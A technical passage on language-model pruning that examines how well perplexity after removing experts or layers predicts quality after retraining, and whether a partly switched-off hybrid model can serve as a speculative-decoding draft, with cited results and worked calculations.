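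Removing a few specific experts can raise perplexity sharply. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts left it at 8.71. The three "super experts" produce the massive activations that attention sinks depend on. They are easy to identify by measuring perplexity, or by recording the size of each expert's output in a single pass. Their largest output values were 744, 540 and 430, and the next-highest expert's was 63.5.

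Even for super experts, perplexity can understate the damage. Removing ten of them from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.3 per cent to zero.

It is more practical to measure ordinary experts in sets than one at a time. Each selection rule gives one set to delete, and one run over the test text measures the resulting increase in perplexity, so comparing five rules takes five runs plus one for the intact model. Jha found another reason to consider sets when examining the Qwen model that kept only a quarter of its experts. The intact model had relied on the deleted experts only 1.0 percentage point more on problems the pruned model failed than on problems it solved, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The failures seem to come from the combined loss of many experts, which scores for individual experts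 would not reveal.

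## What retraining after removal changes

A perplexity ratio measures the effect of removing a component before the model's remaining weights have adjusted. Engineers who remove layers from a model often train it a little more before using it, which reverses part of the damage. If this training reverses more of the damage for some components than for others, the removals that raise perplexity least at first may not give the best models after retraining.

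### Damage that training can repair

Deleting a layer does damage in two ways. The model loses what the layer computed, and the next layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch that carries through to later layers. A small amount of training can adapt these layers to their new inputs, but rebuilding the lost computation may take far more training, or may not be possible with fewer layers.

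Suppose removing layer A raises the loss by 2.0 nats, of which 1.9 is mismatch that retraining can repair, while removing layer B raises it by 0.5 nats, of which 0.2 is repairable. Removing A multiplies perplexity by 7.4 before retraining and 1.1 after, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 for B, so A becomes the better layer to remove once the model is retrained. A block that mainly supplies massive activations could behave like A, because the rest of the model may need little more than a constant in its place.

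### Repair methods

Full fine-tuning updates every remaining weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, *B* might have 8 columns and *A* might have 8 rows, which gives 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pruned model. QLoRA saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits.

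In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after deleting its last 8 layers. They also tried training only the output head (the final prediction step) and the last three remaining layers. The intact model averaged 63.0 per cent on their eight multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Trainable weights | Memory | Time on two A100 GPUs | Average accuracy |
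|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 16 million | 46 GB | 2.9 hours | 52.7% |
| QLoRA | 16 million | 14 GB | 4.8 hours | 51.7% |
| Output head and last three layers | 1,180 million | 48 GB | 2.2 hours | 58.1% |

Accuracy also depends on the training text. With the third method, it was 59.8 per cent after training on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers, but 41.7 per cent after training on MMLU questions.

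Another option is to train the pruned model on answers that the intact model generates. Distillation trains the pruned model to match a teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so it also learns which alternatives the teacher assigned high probability. The teacher may be the intact model or a different one. With enough compute, either kind of training can run to billions of tokens.

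### How many layers can go, and which

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of consecutive layers that barely turn the residual stream. To remove *n* layers, they compared the stream entering the block with the stream leaving it:

*d* = (1/π) arccos[ *h*ₗ · *h*ₗ₊ₙ / (|*h*ₗ| |*h*ₗ₊ₙ|) ]

The distance *d* is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers measured *d* at the last token of each passage, averaged it over many passages, and deleted the block with the smallest average. They then fine-tuned the remaining model with QLoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They did this for seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters.

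MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop occurred with 45 to 55 per cent of layers removed in Llama-2 models, about 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in Qwen models. Retraining raised accuracy modestly and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before the drop.

Before repair, text loss jumped to roughly the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. After repair, it rose slowly and smoothly through that point, so a repaired model can have a respectable perplexity and still be unable to answer exam questions. The loss before repair was therefore the better guide to how many layers to remove.

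The loss before retraining was a poor guide to which layers to remove. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the final one, without using any measurement to choose them. Before retraining, the loss rose rapidly after even a small cut, much faster than with the blocks chosen by distance. After retraining, the two loss curves nearly coincided, and question-answering accuracy was similar. The researchers conclude that retraining repairs the mismatch where the layers were cut out and does not teach the model new knowledge.

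GSM8K and HellaSwag scores began to fall with the first layers removed from Llama-2-70B. MMLU accuracy kept its flat region even when the model wrote out its reasoning, so long answers alone don't explain the early fall. Part of it may come from the choice of layers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, chose which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B by measuring the accuracy lost on each task's training questions. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 per cent with 22 per cent of the layers removed, compared with 79 per cent for the intact model.

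### Selection rules compared after fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues used seven selection rules to remove about a quarter of the layers from each of four models, then retrained every pruned version with the same LoRA recipe. The perplexity rule was a one-shot ranking on WikiText-2. The table leaves out two rules that were based on weight size and did badly on most of the models.

| Model | Intact | Last layers | Perplexity | Gradient score | Similarity | Random |
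|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 40.8 | 48.7 | 41.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemma2-2B-It | 58.9 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-It | 63.0 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 40.8 | 31.1 |

Deleting the last layers, which Lu and colleagues call a simple and reliable choice, beat the perplexity rule by 5.3 points on average. However, the whole lead comes from two of the eight tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU. Llama scored 63.4 and 54.5 per cent on these without its last layers, but 33.7 and 27.2 when layers were removed by perplexity. On the other six tests, the perplexity rule was ahead by 0.7 points, averaged over the four models. Ranking layers by perplexity on encyclopedia text therefore led to lower exam scores than deleting the last layers, but it did as well on commonsense and simple science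 questions.

The gap between methods of choosing which layers to remove also depends on how the model is retrained. In Llama, after retraining with LoRA, deleting the last layers scored 4.7 points higher than deleting layers chosen by gradient score. The lead was only 1.1 points after training the output head and last three layers.

Hinostroza and colleagues found an even larger effect of repair. When they removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B without repairing it, the average score over eight benchmarks was 67.5 per cent if they chose layers by task accuracy, 59.5 by similarity and 54.9 by perplexity, compared with 70.0 for the intact model. They then repaired pruned models with LoRA for up to ten passes through the training data and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect. On this scale, the accuracy rule scored 60.5 and similarity 59.6, and even removing layers at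 random was competitive. With half the layers removed, the scores differed more, at 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for similarity and 20.5 for random choice.

Lu and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers, but choosing them at random did far worse in three of their models. They retrained less, with two passes through general instruction data, whereas Hinostroza and colleagues made up to ten passes through the task's own training set. Hinostroza and colleagues also averaged five random draws and reported the score from whichever pass did best on the test set, which inflates the results for every method.

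*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports a similar effect for individual weights. Large gaps between rules for choosing which weights to remove mostly close once the remaining weights readjust, particularly in bigger models. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen code model even did better after fine-tuning when 10 or 15 per cent had been pruned than when 5 per cent had.

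When a modest share of layers is removed and the model is then thoroughly retrained, the choice of layers may therefore matter too little for a perplexity ranking to be useful. The choice matters more when retraining is light or many layers are removed, but these comparisons don't show that perplexity is the best way to choose them.

### Initial perplexity and 50 billion tokens of retraining

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, come closest to directly comparing how much removal harms a model before and after retraining. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, halved it in eight ways, and retrained every version on the same 50 billion tokens. Four methods removed whole structures. Minitron-depth deleted the consecutive layers whose removal raised validation loss least, Minitron-width and FLAP made the layers narrower, and Sheared LLaMA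 learned which structures to remove. The other four set individual weights to zero, either anywhere or in a fixed pattern of two in every four.

| Method | WikiText-2 perplexity after pruning | After retraining | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, anywhere | 11.9 | 8.44 | 67.5% |
| Wanda, anywhere | 15.0 | 8.37 | 68.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 15.2 | 8.63 | 65.9% |
| SparseGPT, two in four | 20.3 | 8.90 | 66.7% |
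| FLAP | 57.0 | 7.97 | 66.5% |
| Wanda, two in four | 67.1 | 9.15 | 66.7% |
| Minitron-depth | 364.2 | 9.41 | 64.4% |
| Minitron-width | 36,761.5 | 9.01 | 66.3% |

Retraining shrank the range of log-perplexities from 8.0 nats to 0.17 nats. Minitron-width was worse than Minitron-depth by a factor of 100 before retraining, but better on both measures afterward. Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity just after pruning poorly predicts final quality.

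That is clearly true of the size of the damage, but less clearly true of the order of the methods. The rank correlations, calculated from the table, are 0.67 between initial and final perplexity and 0.65 between low initial perplexity and high final accuracy. Neither is significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires about 0.74 with eight methods. Some of the agreement also comes from mixing two kinds of pruning, since zeroing individual weights tends to do less damage and leave a more accurate model than removing whole structures. Among the four methods that remove whole structures, the correlation with final accuracy is zero, though four points are too few to establish much.

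When enough layers are removed, the remaining weights hardly affect how well the model performs after retraining. Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of a model's 32 layers and retrained it on 50 billion tokens, reaching a perplexity of 25.5. A model of the same shape trained from random weights on the same tokens reached 25.2.

### Instruction-following fails early

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, used a gradient-based score to choose which attention heads and feed-forward channels to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 30 per cent removed, the model's score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it could rarely produce correctly structured output. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, and language-modelling measures, including perplexity, worsened last. Some of the apparent loss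 of knowledge may therefore be a failure to answer in the expected form.

This affects the choice of repair data. In a smaller Llama model, distillation on general instructions produced an average gain of 0.010, slightly more than the 0.005 from mathematics problems alone. Both gains are tiny, but the training budget was also small, at 1.5 million tokens per dataset.

Salim and colleagues also found that pruning made the original ranking less accurate even before retraining. When they scored the surviving heads and channels again, the rank correlation with the original scores was at least 0.95 after a 10 per cent cut but only 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50 per cent cut. The most and least important parts mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle shifted.

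### Limits on the recovery of reasoning

In the single-layer sweeps described earlier, Shrestha and colleagues also found a specific loss in programming. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote far more code with unmatched brackets after they removed layer 23.

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models, then retrained them with QLoRA on a single 80 GB GPU. The training data consisted of answers that the intact models generated for roughly 90,000 prompts. The table shows each retrained model's score as a percentage of the intact model's score when the removed layers were chosen by similarity.

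| Model | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 63.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 46.8 |

Classification here means multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood. Generation averages GSM8K, two programming tests and summarisation.

Llama kept much more of its generation score when it was trained on the intact model's own answers than when it was trained on the dataset's original answers, which left it with 32.2 per cent. But more than half of the improvement came from summarisation, where retention rose from 7 to 75 per cent. On MBPP+, one of the programming tests, retention rose only from 31 to 39 per cent.

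Deleting the last layers did best in Lu and colleagues' comparison but was much less successful here. With this rule, Llama kept 89.5 per cent of its classification score but only 36.6 per cent of its generation score. On generation, the rule also did worse than the similarity rule in Qwen, though slightly better in Mistral. A rule that does best on multiple-choice tests after retraining may be a bad choice for a model that has to write solutions.

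Simple probes show that some basic skills were still missing after the repair. These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen:

| Task | Intact | Seven layers removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the digit that answers a simple sum | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Write the answer to the same sum | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Supply one missing closing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Shrestha and colleagues then had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the repaired one. Pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors went from 67 to 66. But the repaired model gets 70.6 per cent of the problems wrong, compared with 10.6 per cent for the intact one. Per 100 problems, logic errors therefore rose from about 7 to 47 and pure arithmetic errors from about 1.5 to 16. Most of the new failures are logic errors, although arithmetic errors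 grew by a larger factor.

A stronger repair updated every weight, using the intact models' own solutions to GSM8K training problems:

| Model | Layers removed | Layers chosen by | Intact accuracy | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | Similarity | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | GSM8K accuracy | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | Similarity | 46.1% | 11.3% |

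Llama had started from 0.9 per cent and Qwen from 2.1, so the training recovered a lot, but all three models stayed far below their original scores. Mistral's result is partly due to its training data, because only 42.6 per cent of its own solutions were correct. Further recovery is possible, since Llama reached 60.1 per cent on GSM8K with the less resource-intensive QLoRA repair on general prompts, 8.6 points higher than with full training on GSM8K itself.

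Training Qwen on a million self-generated answers to general prompts, about ten times the usual budget, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 29.4 to 47.9 per cent. Its scores on MBPP+ and summarisation fell, so average retention rose only from 46.8 to 48.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, raised GSM8K retention from 33 to 42 per cent.

Removing fewer layers preserved more of Llama's generation score. With two or three layers removed, the model kept 80 to 86 per cent of its score and ran about 1.1 times as fast. With eight removed, it ran 1.3 times as fast but kept only 63.4 per cent of its score.

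The model retrained longest in the study was Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model whose developers deleted half of Llama's layers and then distilled it on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K and 15.3 per cent on MBPP+, which Shrestha and colleagues put at 49 and 34 per cent of the original performance. It still failed at simple arithmetic. Its developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions. The public version lacks that training, so this case doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

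Shrestha and colleagues chose layers by similarity, position or GSM8K accuracy, and Minitron's developers chose a block whose removal reduced accuracy only slightly. None of these experiments tests whether removing layers with low perplexity ratios leaves a model that recovers better with retraining.

### Testing the prediction

A direct test would compare many sets of layers from one model:

1. Choose at least 20 sets of the same size, including random ones and some with high perplexity ratios. Equal sizes matter because a larger cut makes both the initial damage and the final result worse, which would create a correlation by itself.

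2. Record the rise in loss for each set before any retraining, on text that plays no part in the repair.

3. Retrain every version with the same method, data and number of tokens. Either fix the learning rate or give each version the same short search for a good one, as Xu and colleagues did. Repeat some runs with different random seeds to measure the noise.

4. Compare the recorded costs with final loss, multiple-choice accuracy and generated solutions separately. With 20 sets, a rank correlation of about 0.45 would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

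5. Check whether the costs predict better than layer position or similarity, and repeat the test with a deeper cut.

Lu and colleagues' most accurate repair took 2.2 hours on two A100 GPUs, so using it to retrain 20 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model once each would take about 44 hours. Measuring each version's loss again after a few minutes of repair would add little time, and might predict the final result better than the increase in perplexity right after removal.

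## Predicting whether part of a model can draft for the whole

In speculative decoding, a draft model that uses less compute proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them, so the final text is as good as the full model's own. The draft model can be the full model with some components switched off, without any retraining. Borobia and colleagues propose using the perplexity ratio to predict when such a draft model will work.

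### How speculative decoding works

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes, and each run reads all the weights from memory. Scoring tokens that already exist is much faster, because one run covers many positions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Draft & Verify* that LLaMA-2-13B on an A100 GPU can take up to 100 times as long to write 128 tokens as to score 128 tokens in one run.

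Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, exploit this difference. Each round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes *k* tokens, one after another.

2. The full model scores all *k* tokens in a single run, which gives its own prediction at each position and one for the position after the last.

3. Working from left to right, the program accepts or rejects each draft token. At the first rejection it discards all the tokens that follow.

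4. The full model's prediction supplies one more token, either a replacement for the rejected one or an extra token if all *k* passed.

With greedy decoding, a draft token passes if it is also the full model's top choice. With sampling, let *p*(*x*) be the probability the full model gives to token *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability the draft model gives it. The program accepts *x* with probability

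min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

After a rejection, it draws the replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*), so the replacement is always a token that the draft model underrated. A vocabulary of three tokens shows how this works:

| Token | Full model *p* | Draft *q* | Chance that the draft proposes it and it passes | Chance that it arrives as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
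| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The totals equal the full model's probabilities, as they do for any *p* and *q*. A bad draft therefore slows generation but never changes the distribution of the output.

Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token gives the overall chance of acceptance, here 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance between *p* and *q*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no method that preserves the full model's distribution can reject fewer tokens.

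### When drafting saves time

Let α be the chance that a draft token passes, and let *c* be the time for one run of the draft model divided by the time for one run of the full model. A round always produces one token. It produces a second if the first draft token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If acceptances are independent, the average is 1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ tokens. The round takes as long as 1 + *kc* ordinary steps, so

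speedup = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / [(1 − α)(1 + *kc*)]

With α = 0.8 and *k* = 4, a draft that takes 5 per cent as long as a full run makes generation 2.8 times as fast. A draft with the same acceptance rate that takes 78 per cent as long slows generation to 0.8 times the ordinary speed.

Leviathan and colleagues showed that drafting can save time only if α is greater than *c*. They also found that the drafter with the highest acceptance rate doesn't always give the largest speedup. When three smaller models drafted for an 11-billion-parameter translation model under greedy decoding, the largest had an acceptance rate of 0.82 and gave a speedup of 1.7. The smallest had a rate of 0.75 but gave a speedup of 3.4, because its *c* was about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the largest.

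### A hybrid model that drafts for itself

Borobia and colleagues switched off attention in a hybrid model and let the remaining pathway draft for the intact model. This needs no second model and no training. They tested it on two sizes of Falcon-H1, the parallel hybrid, and on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the sequential one. As a control, they used an ordinary Transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that drafted for itself by skipping a third of its layers. The acceptance rates below are for greedy decoding on Wikipedia text:

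| Model | *R* | Total variation distance | Same top choice | Acceptance, *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 3.15 | 0.302 | 65.8% | 0.680 | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | no figure | 0.307 | 67.1% | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | no figure | 0.473 | 49.6% | 0.520 | 0.326 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 81.96 | 0.803 | 20.3% | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

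The researchers take the two perplexity ratios from their companion ablation study and describe their relationship to acceptance as a perfect inverse correlation. For new hybrids, they propose that the remaining pathway is likely to be a viable draft if switching off attention multiplies perplexity by less than about 5, but not if it multiplies perplexity by more than about 20.

There is good reason to expect some connection between perplexity and how well part of a model drafts. Perplexity is a poor guide to problem-solving partly because it is measured with teacher forcing, which hides how errors build up, but in speculative decoding the full model corrects the text after every rejection. Falcon without attention solved none of 100 GSM8K problems by itself, but as a draft on GSM8K text it had an acceptance rate of 0.495 at *k* = 4, higher than the 0.300 on general instructions and the 0.208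 on MMLU exam questions.

Those three acceptance rates varied by a factor of 2.4 between tasks, and a single ratio measured on Wikipedia text can't capture that variation. Measuring *R* on text from the intended task might capture some of it.

### What two models can establish

Any two points with different values lie on a straight line, so their correlation is always 1 or −1. Even if the ratio and acceptance were unrelated, two points would show an inverse relationship half the time. No model had a ratio between 3.15 and 81.96, so thresholds of, say, 10 and 60 would fit the data as well as 5 and 20.

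The two ratios also come from different interventions, since the Qwen ablation removed feed-forward blocks as well as attention. The Qwen draft lacked six feed-forward blocks too, so the figures don't show whether Qwen's linear attention would draft badly with those blocks in place. Comparing one model of each kind can't separate the effect of parallel or sequential design from other differences between the Falcon and Qwen families. The larger Falcon model makes the acceptance result for that family more convincing, but it doesn't help test the ratio because the study gives no perplexity for it without attention.

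A comparison within Qwen is more informative. Borobia and colleagues tried three ways of making a draft from the same model, with *k* = 4 and greedy decoding:

| Qwen3.5-0.8B draft | Layers skipped | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention layers only | 6 of 24 | 0.019 |
| A third of the layers, chosen uniformly | 8 of 24 | 0.233 |
| First half of the model only | 12 of 24 | 0.000 |

Skipping eight layers of mixed types worked 12 times better than skipping the six attention layers, so the failure can't be due to the number of missing layers. The researchers argue that uniform skipping preserves the alternation between linear and softmax attention that the later layers were trained on.

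This comparison could also have tested the thresholds, but the study doesn't report perplexity for the uniform draft. In the companion study, randomly removing six layers, but never layer 0, gave an average ratio of about 46. If skipping eight layers uniformly gives a similar ratio, the uniform draft reached almost two-thirds of Falcon's acceptance rate despite a ratio well above the upper threshold.

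Borobia and colleagues also recommend the attention-off draft over layer skipping in parallel hybrids, because at *k* = 2 Falcon had a rate of 0.680 with attention off, while the Transformer had 0.520 with layer skipping. These are two different models, and at *k* = 8 their rates were almost equal. Nobody has yet reported a layer-skipping draft for Falcon.

A proper test would create many drafts from one model by skipping different layers, with perplexity ratios ranging from just above 1 to 100 or more, and measure the acceptance rate of each. The random removals in the companion study would be a convenient start because their perplexities are already known.

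### What the acceptance figures count

Borobia and colleagues define their acceptance rate as the share of *k*-token drafts in which every token passes, so the rate should fall steeply as drafts get longer. If each Qwen draft token had an independent 20.3 per cent chance of passing, the rate would be 0.041 for two tokens and 0.0017 for four. The published rate for four tokens is 0.019, eleven times as high.

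Qwen's rates instead halve each time the draft length doubles, as they would if the rate were the number of accepted tokens divided by *k*. *FastDraft* (2024) uses this second definition, and the published figures fit it closely. If each of the 200 test prompts supplied one round, 15 accepted tokens would give rates of 15/400, 15/800 and 15/1,600, which round to 0.038, 0.019 and 0.009.

On this reading, Falcon's 0.370 at *k* = 4 means that an average of 1.48 of the four drafted tokens passed, not that 37 per cent of the drafts passed whole. The equivalent average for Qwen is 0.08. The gap between the models is still huge, but the rates can't be used in the speedup formula as α, the chance that a single token passes.

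The study's own speed estimate supports the same reading. The researchers put the cost of Falcon's draft at 78.4 per cent of the full model's arithmetic and predict a speed of 0.92 times ordinary decoding at *k* = 2. Their formula, which is the one given earlier, produces 0.83 with α = 0.68. Counting accepted tokens directly gives the published figure:

(1 + 2 × 0.68) / (1 + 2 × 0.784) = 0.92

### Slower than ordinary decoding

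Both estimates are below 1, so even the successful draft is predicted to slow generation down. Counting accepted tokens in the same way, the predicted speed falls with longer drafts, to 0.60 at *k* = 4 and 0.34 at *k* = 8. The measured speeds were lower than predicted, at 0.34 for *k* = 2, 0.31 for *k* = 4 and 0.25 for *k* = 8. Borobia and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their research code, which switched modes in Python and did not share stored attention data between drafting and checking.

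Better code can't reduce the computation that drafting requires. If drafting a token takes 78.4 per cent of the full model's computation, the speedup can only approach 1/0.784, or 1.28, even if every drafted token is accepted and however long the drafts are. Falcon's total variation distance implies that about 70 per cent of its drafted tokens would be accepted under sampling. Since 0.70 is less than 0.784, no draft length would save time with that much computation per drafted token.

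The draft's running time relative to the full model's could fall on long texts, where attention takes up more of the full model's time than a count of arithmetic operations suggests. If the draft took half as long as the full model and the full model still accepted 70 per cent of the drafted tokens, drafting one token at a time would give a speedup of 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. But the acceptance rate might also change, because the draft would lack the attention that reaches furthest back in the text.

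Layer skipping in Qwen has the same problem. At *k* = 4, its 0.233 acceptance rate means 0.93 accepted tokens per round, and running two-thirds of the layers takes roughly two-thirds as long as a full run. The predicted speed is therefore about 0.53 times that of ordinary decoding, so decoding would still be slower despite a twelvefold improvement in acceptance.

### What a low ratio guarantees

If the full model generated the test text by sampling from its own predictions, the perplexity ratio *R* puts a lower limit on acceptance under sampling. The rise in loss, ln *R*, is the average of ln *p*(*x*) − ln *q*(*x*) over the tokens *x* in the text. Under that assumption, it estimates the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's predictions to the draft's.

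A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance at each position:

distance ≤ √(divergence / 2)

The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the inequality also holds for the averages over the whole text. Acceptance is 1 minus the distance, which gives

expected acceptance ≥ 1 − √(ln *R* / 2)

The three-token example has a divergence of 0.090 nats, so *R* is 1.09 and the formula guarantees an acceptance of at least 0.79, close to the true value of 0.80. For Falcon, ln 3.15 is 1.15 and the guarantee is 0.24, far below the 0.70 implied by its measured distance. Above a ratio of about 7.4, the formula guarantees nothing. Another standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, still guarantees an acceptance of at least 1/(2*R*), but this is only 0.006 at Qwen's ratio.

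Since drafting saves time only if acceptance exceeds the cost ratio *c*, the formula can also be turned into a threshold. A speedup is guaranteed if ln *R* is less than 2(1 − *c*)²:

| Cost of the draft, *c* | Largest *R* that guarantees a speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.784 | 1.10 |

These limits are cautious, and many drafts with higher ratios would also save time. But the limits show why a single threshold of 5 can't suit every model. A ratio of 5 might be good enough for a separate draft model that takes almost no compute to run, while a draft that runs most of the full model has to match the full model's predictions almost perfectly to save time.

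The guarantee doesn't hold for text written by people, such as the articles in WikiText-2. On such text, ln *R* is not a divergence and can even be negative, as it was for some of the pruned mixture-of-experts models. An engineer can avoid this problem by sampling a few hundred passages from the full model at temperature 1 (leaving its probabilities unmodified) and measuring *R* on those.

### Why a high ratio rules nothing out

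*R* does not set an upper limit on acceptance. A draft could match the full model perfectly on 80 per cent of tokens and have a loss 22 nats higher on each of the others. The average rise in loss would be 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 nats, so *R* would be about 81, almost the same as for Qwen without attention. Yet at least 80 per cent of the draft's tokens would be accepted, and it would be an excellent draft if it used little enough compute.

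Losing 22 nats is extreme, but a draft can also have a ratio of about 81 with smaller losses, if it is perfect on half the tokens and loses 8.8 nats on each of the rest. On those bad tokens it would divide the correct token's probability by about 6,600, which is plausible for a badly damaged model, and half of its tokens would still pass.

The ratio and the acceptance rate weigh mistakes differently. Each rejection lowers the acceptance rate by the same amount, however wrong the draft was, while the loss on a token has no upper limit. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on training draft models, describes a token that has a small probability ε under the full model and ε*e*⁻ᴹ under the draft. As *M* grows, the token's contribution to a loss based on logarithms grows without limit, but its contribution to the total variation distance never exceeds ε.

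One could identify such a draft from its per-token losses. If the median rise in loss is close to zero and a minority of tokens account for most of the average rise, the draft would probably do better than the ratio suggests.

Greedy decoding breaks the connection in the other direction too. In the three-token example, the full model's top choice is A and the draft's is B, so greedy decoding would always reject the draft even though *R* is only 1.09. In *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, Sharma (2026) works out exactly how much divergence a greedy match can survive. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the full model's two highest probabilities, the draft must have the same top choice whenever the divergence is below

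*p*₁ ln[2*p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂)] + *p*₂ ln[2*p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂)]

For the three-token example, the limit is 0.051 nats, less than the actual 0.090. If the full model is confident, with *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the limit rises to 0.46. If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, it is only 0.0017. The limit can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so when a ratio above 2 is spread evenly over the tokens, no greedy match is guaranteed. Matches can still be common without that guarantee. Falcon's ratio was well above 2, and it still matched the full model's top choice on about two-thirds of tokens.

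### More direct predictors

The two runs that produce the perplexity ratio also produce the full predictions *p* and *q* at every position. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token gives the acceptance rate under sampling, and comparing the top choices gives the greedy match rate. Both take almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to rely on the ratio alone. Borobia and colleagues recommend the ratio because it takes minutes, whereas measuring acceptance requires a working drafting system, but these two calculations don't require one either.

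The four models in the study offer a small test. Ranking them by total variation distance gives the same order as ranking them by acceptance at *k* = 2 and at *k* = 4. Ranking them by top-choice agreement swaps only the two similar Falcon models. The exact values match less well. Qwen's draft had the same top choice as the full model on 20.3 per cent of tokens, which should produce at least 0.2 accepted tokens per round, but the drafting runs produced about 0.08. The researchers measured agreement on 100 prompts and acceptance on 200, so sampling differences may explain part of the gap. They also calculated the distance from only the 100 highest-scoring tokens.

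The right predictor depends on how the model will choose its tokens. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured both quantities while a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafted mathematical reasoning for a 7-billion-parameter one. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 made the choice of tokens more random:

| Temperature | Draft token matches the full model's top choice | Acceptance probability |
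|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| 0.6 | 0.886 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.836 | 0.915 |

The match rate fell by eight points while acceptance hardly changed. For words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, the match rate fell from 0.707 to 0.520 but acceptance rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.809. Comparing only top choices would therefore have been a misleading way to predict acceptance under sampling. Temperature also changes *p* and *q*, so the distance between them measured at temperature 1 is only approximate for a model that will run at 0.6.

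Accuracy on benchmarks is a much weaker predictor. *Decoding Speculative Decoding* (Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman, 2024) reports more than 350 experiments with two target models of about 65 billion parameters. A drafter's accuracy on HellaSwag correlated only weakly with the number of tokens the target accepted. The paper suggests this is because most tokens in a sentence are not the content words that decide whether an answer is right. It did not test perplexity, which averages over all tokens and so might predict acceptance better.

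### How other methods choose which layers to skip

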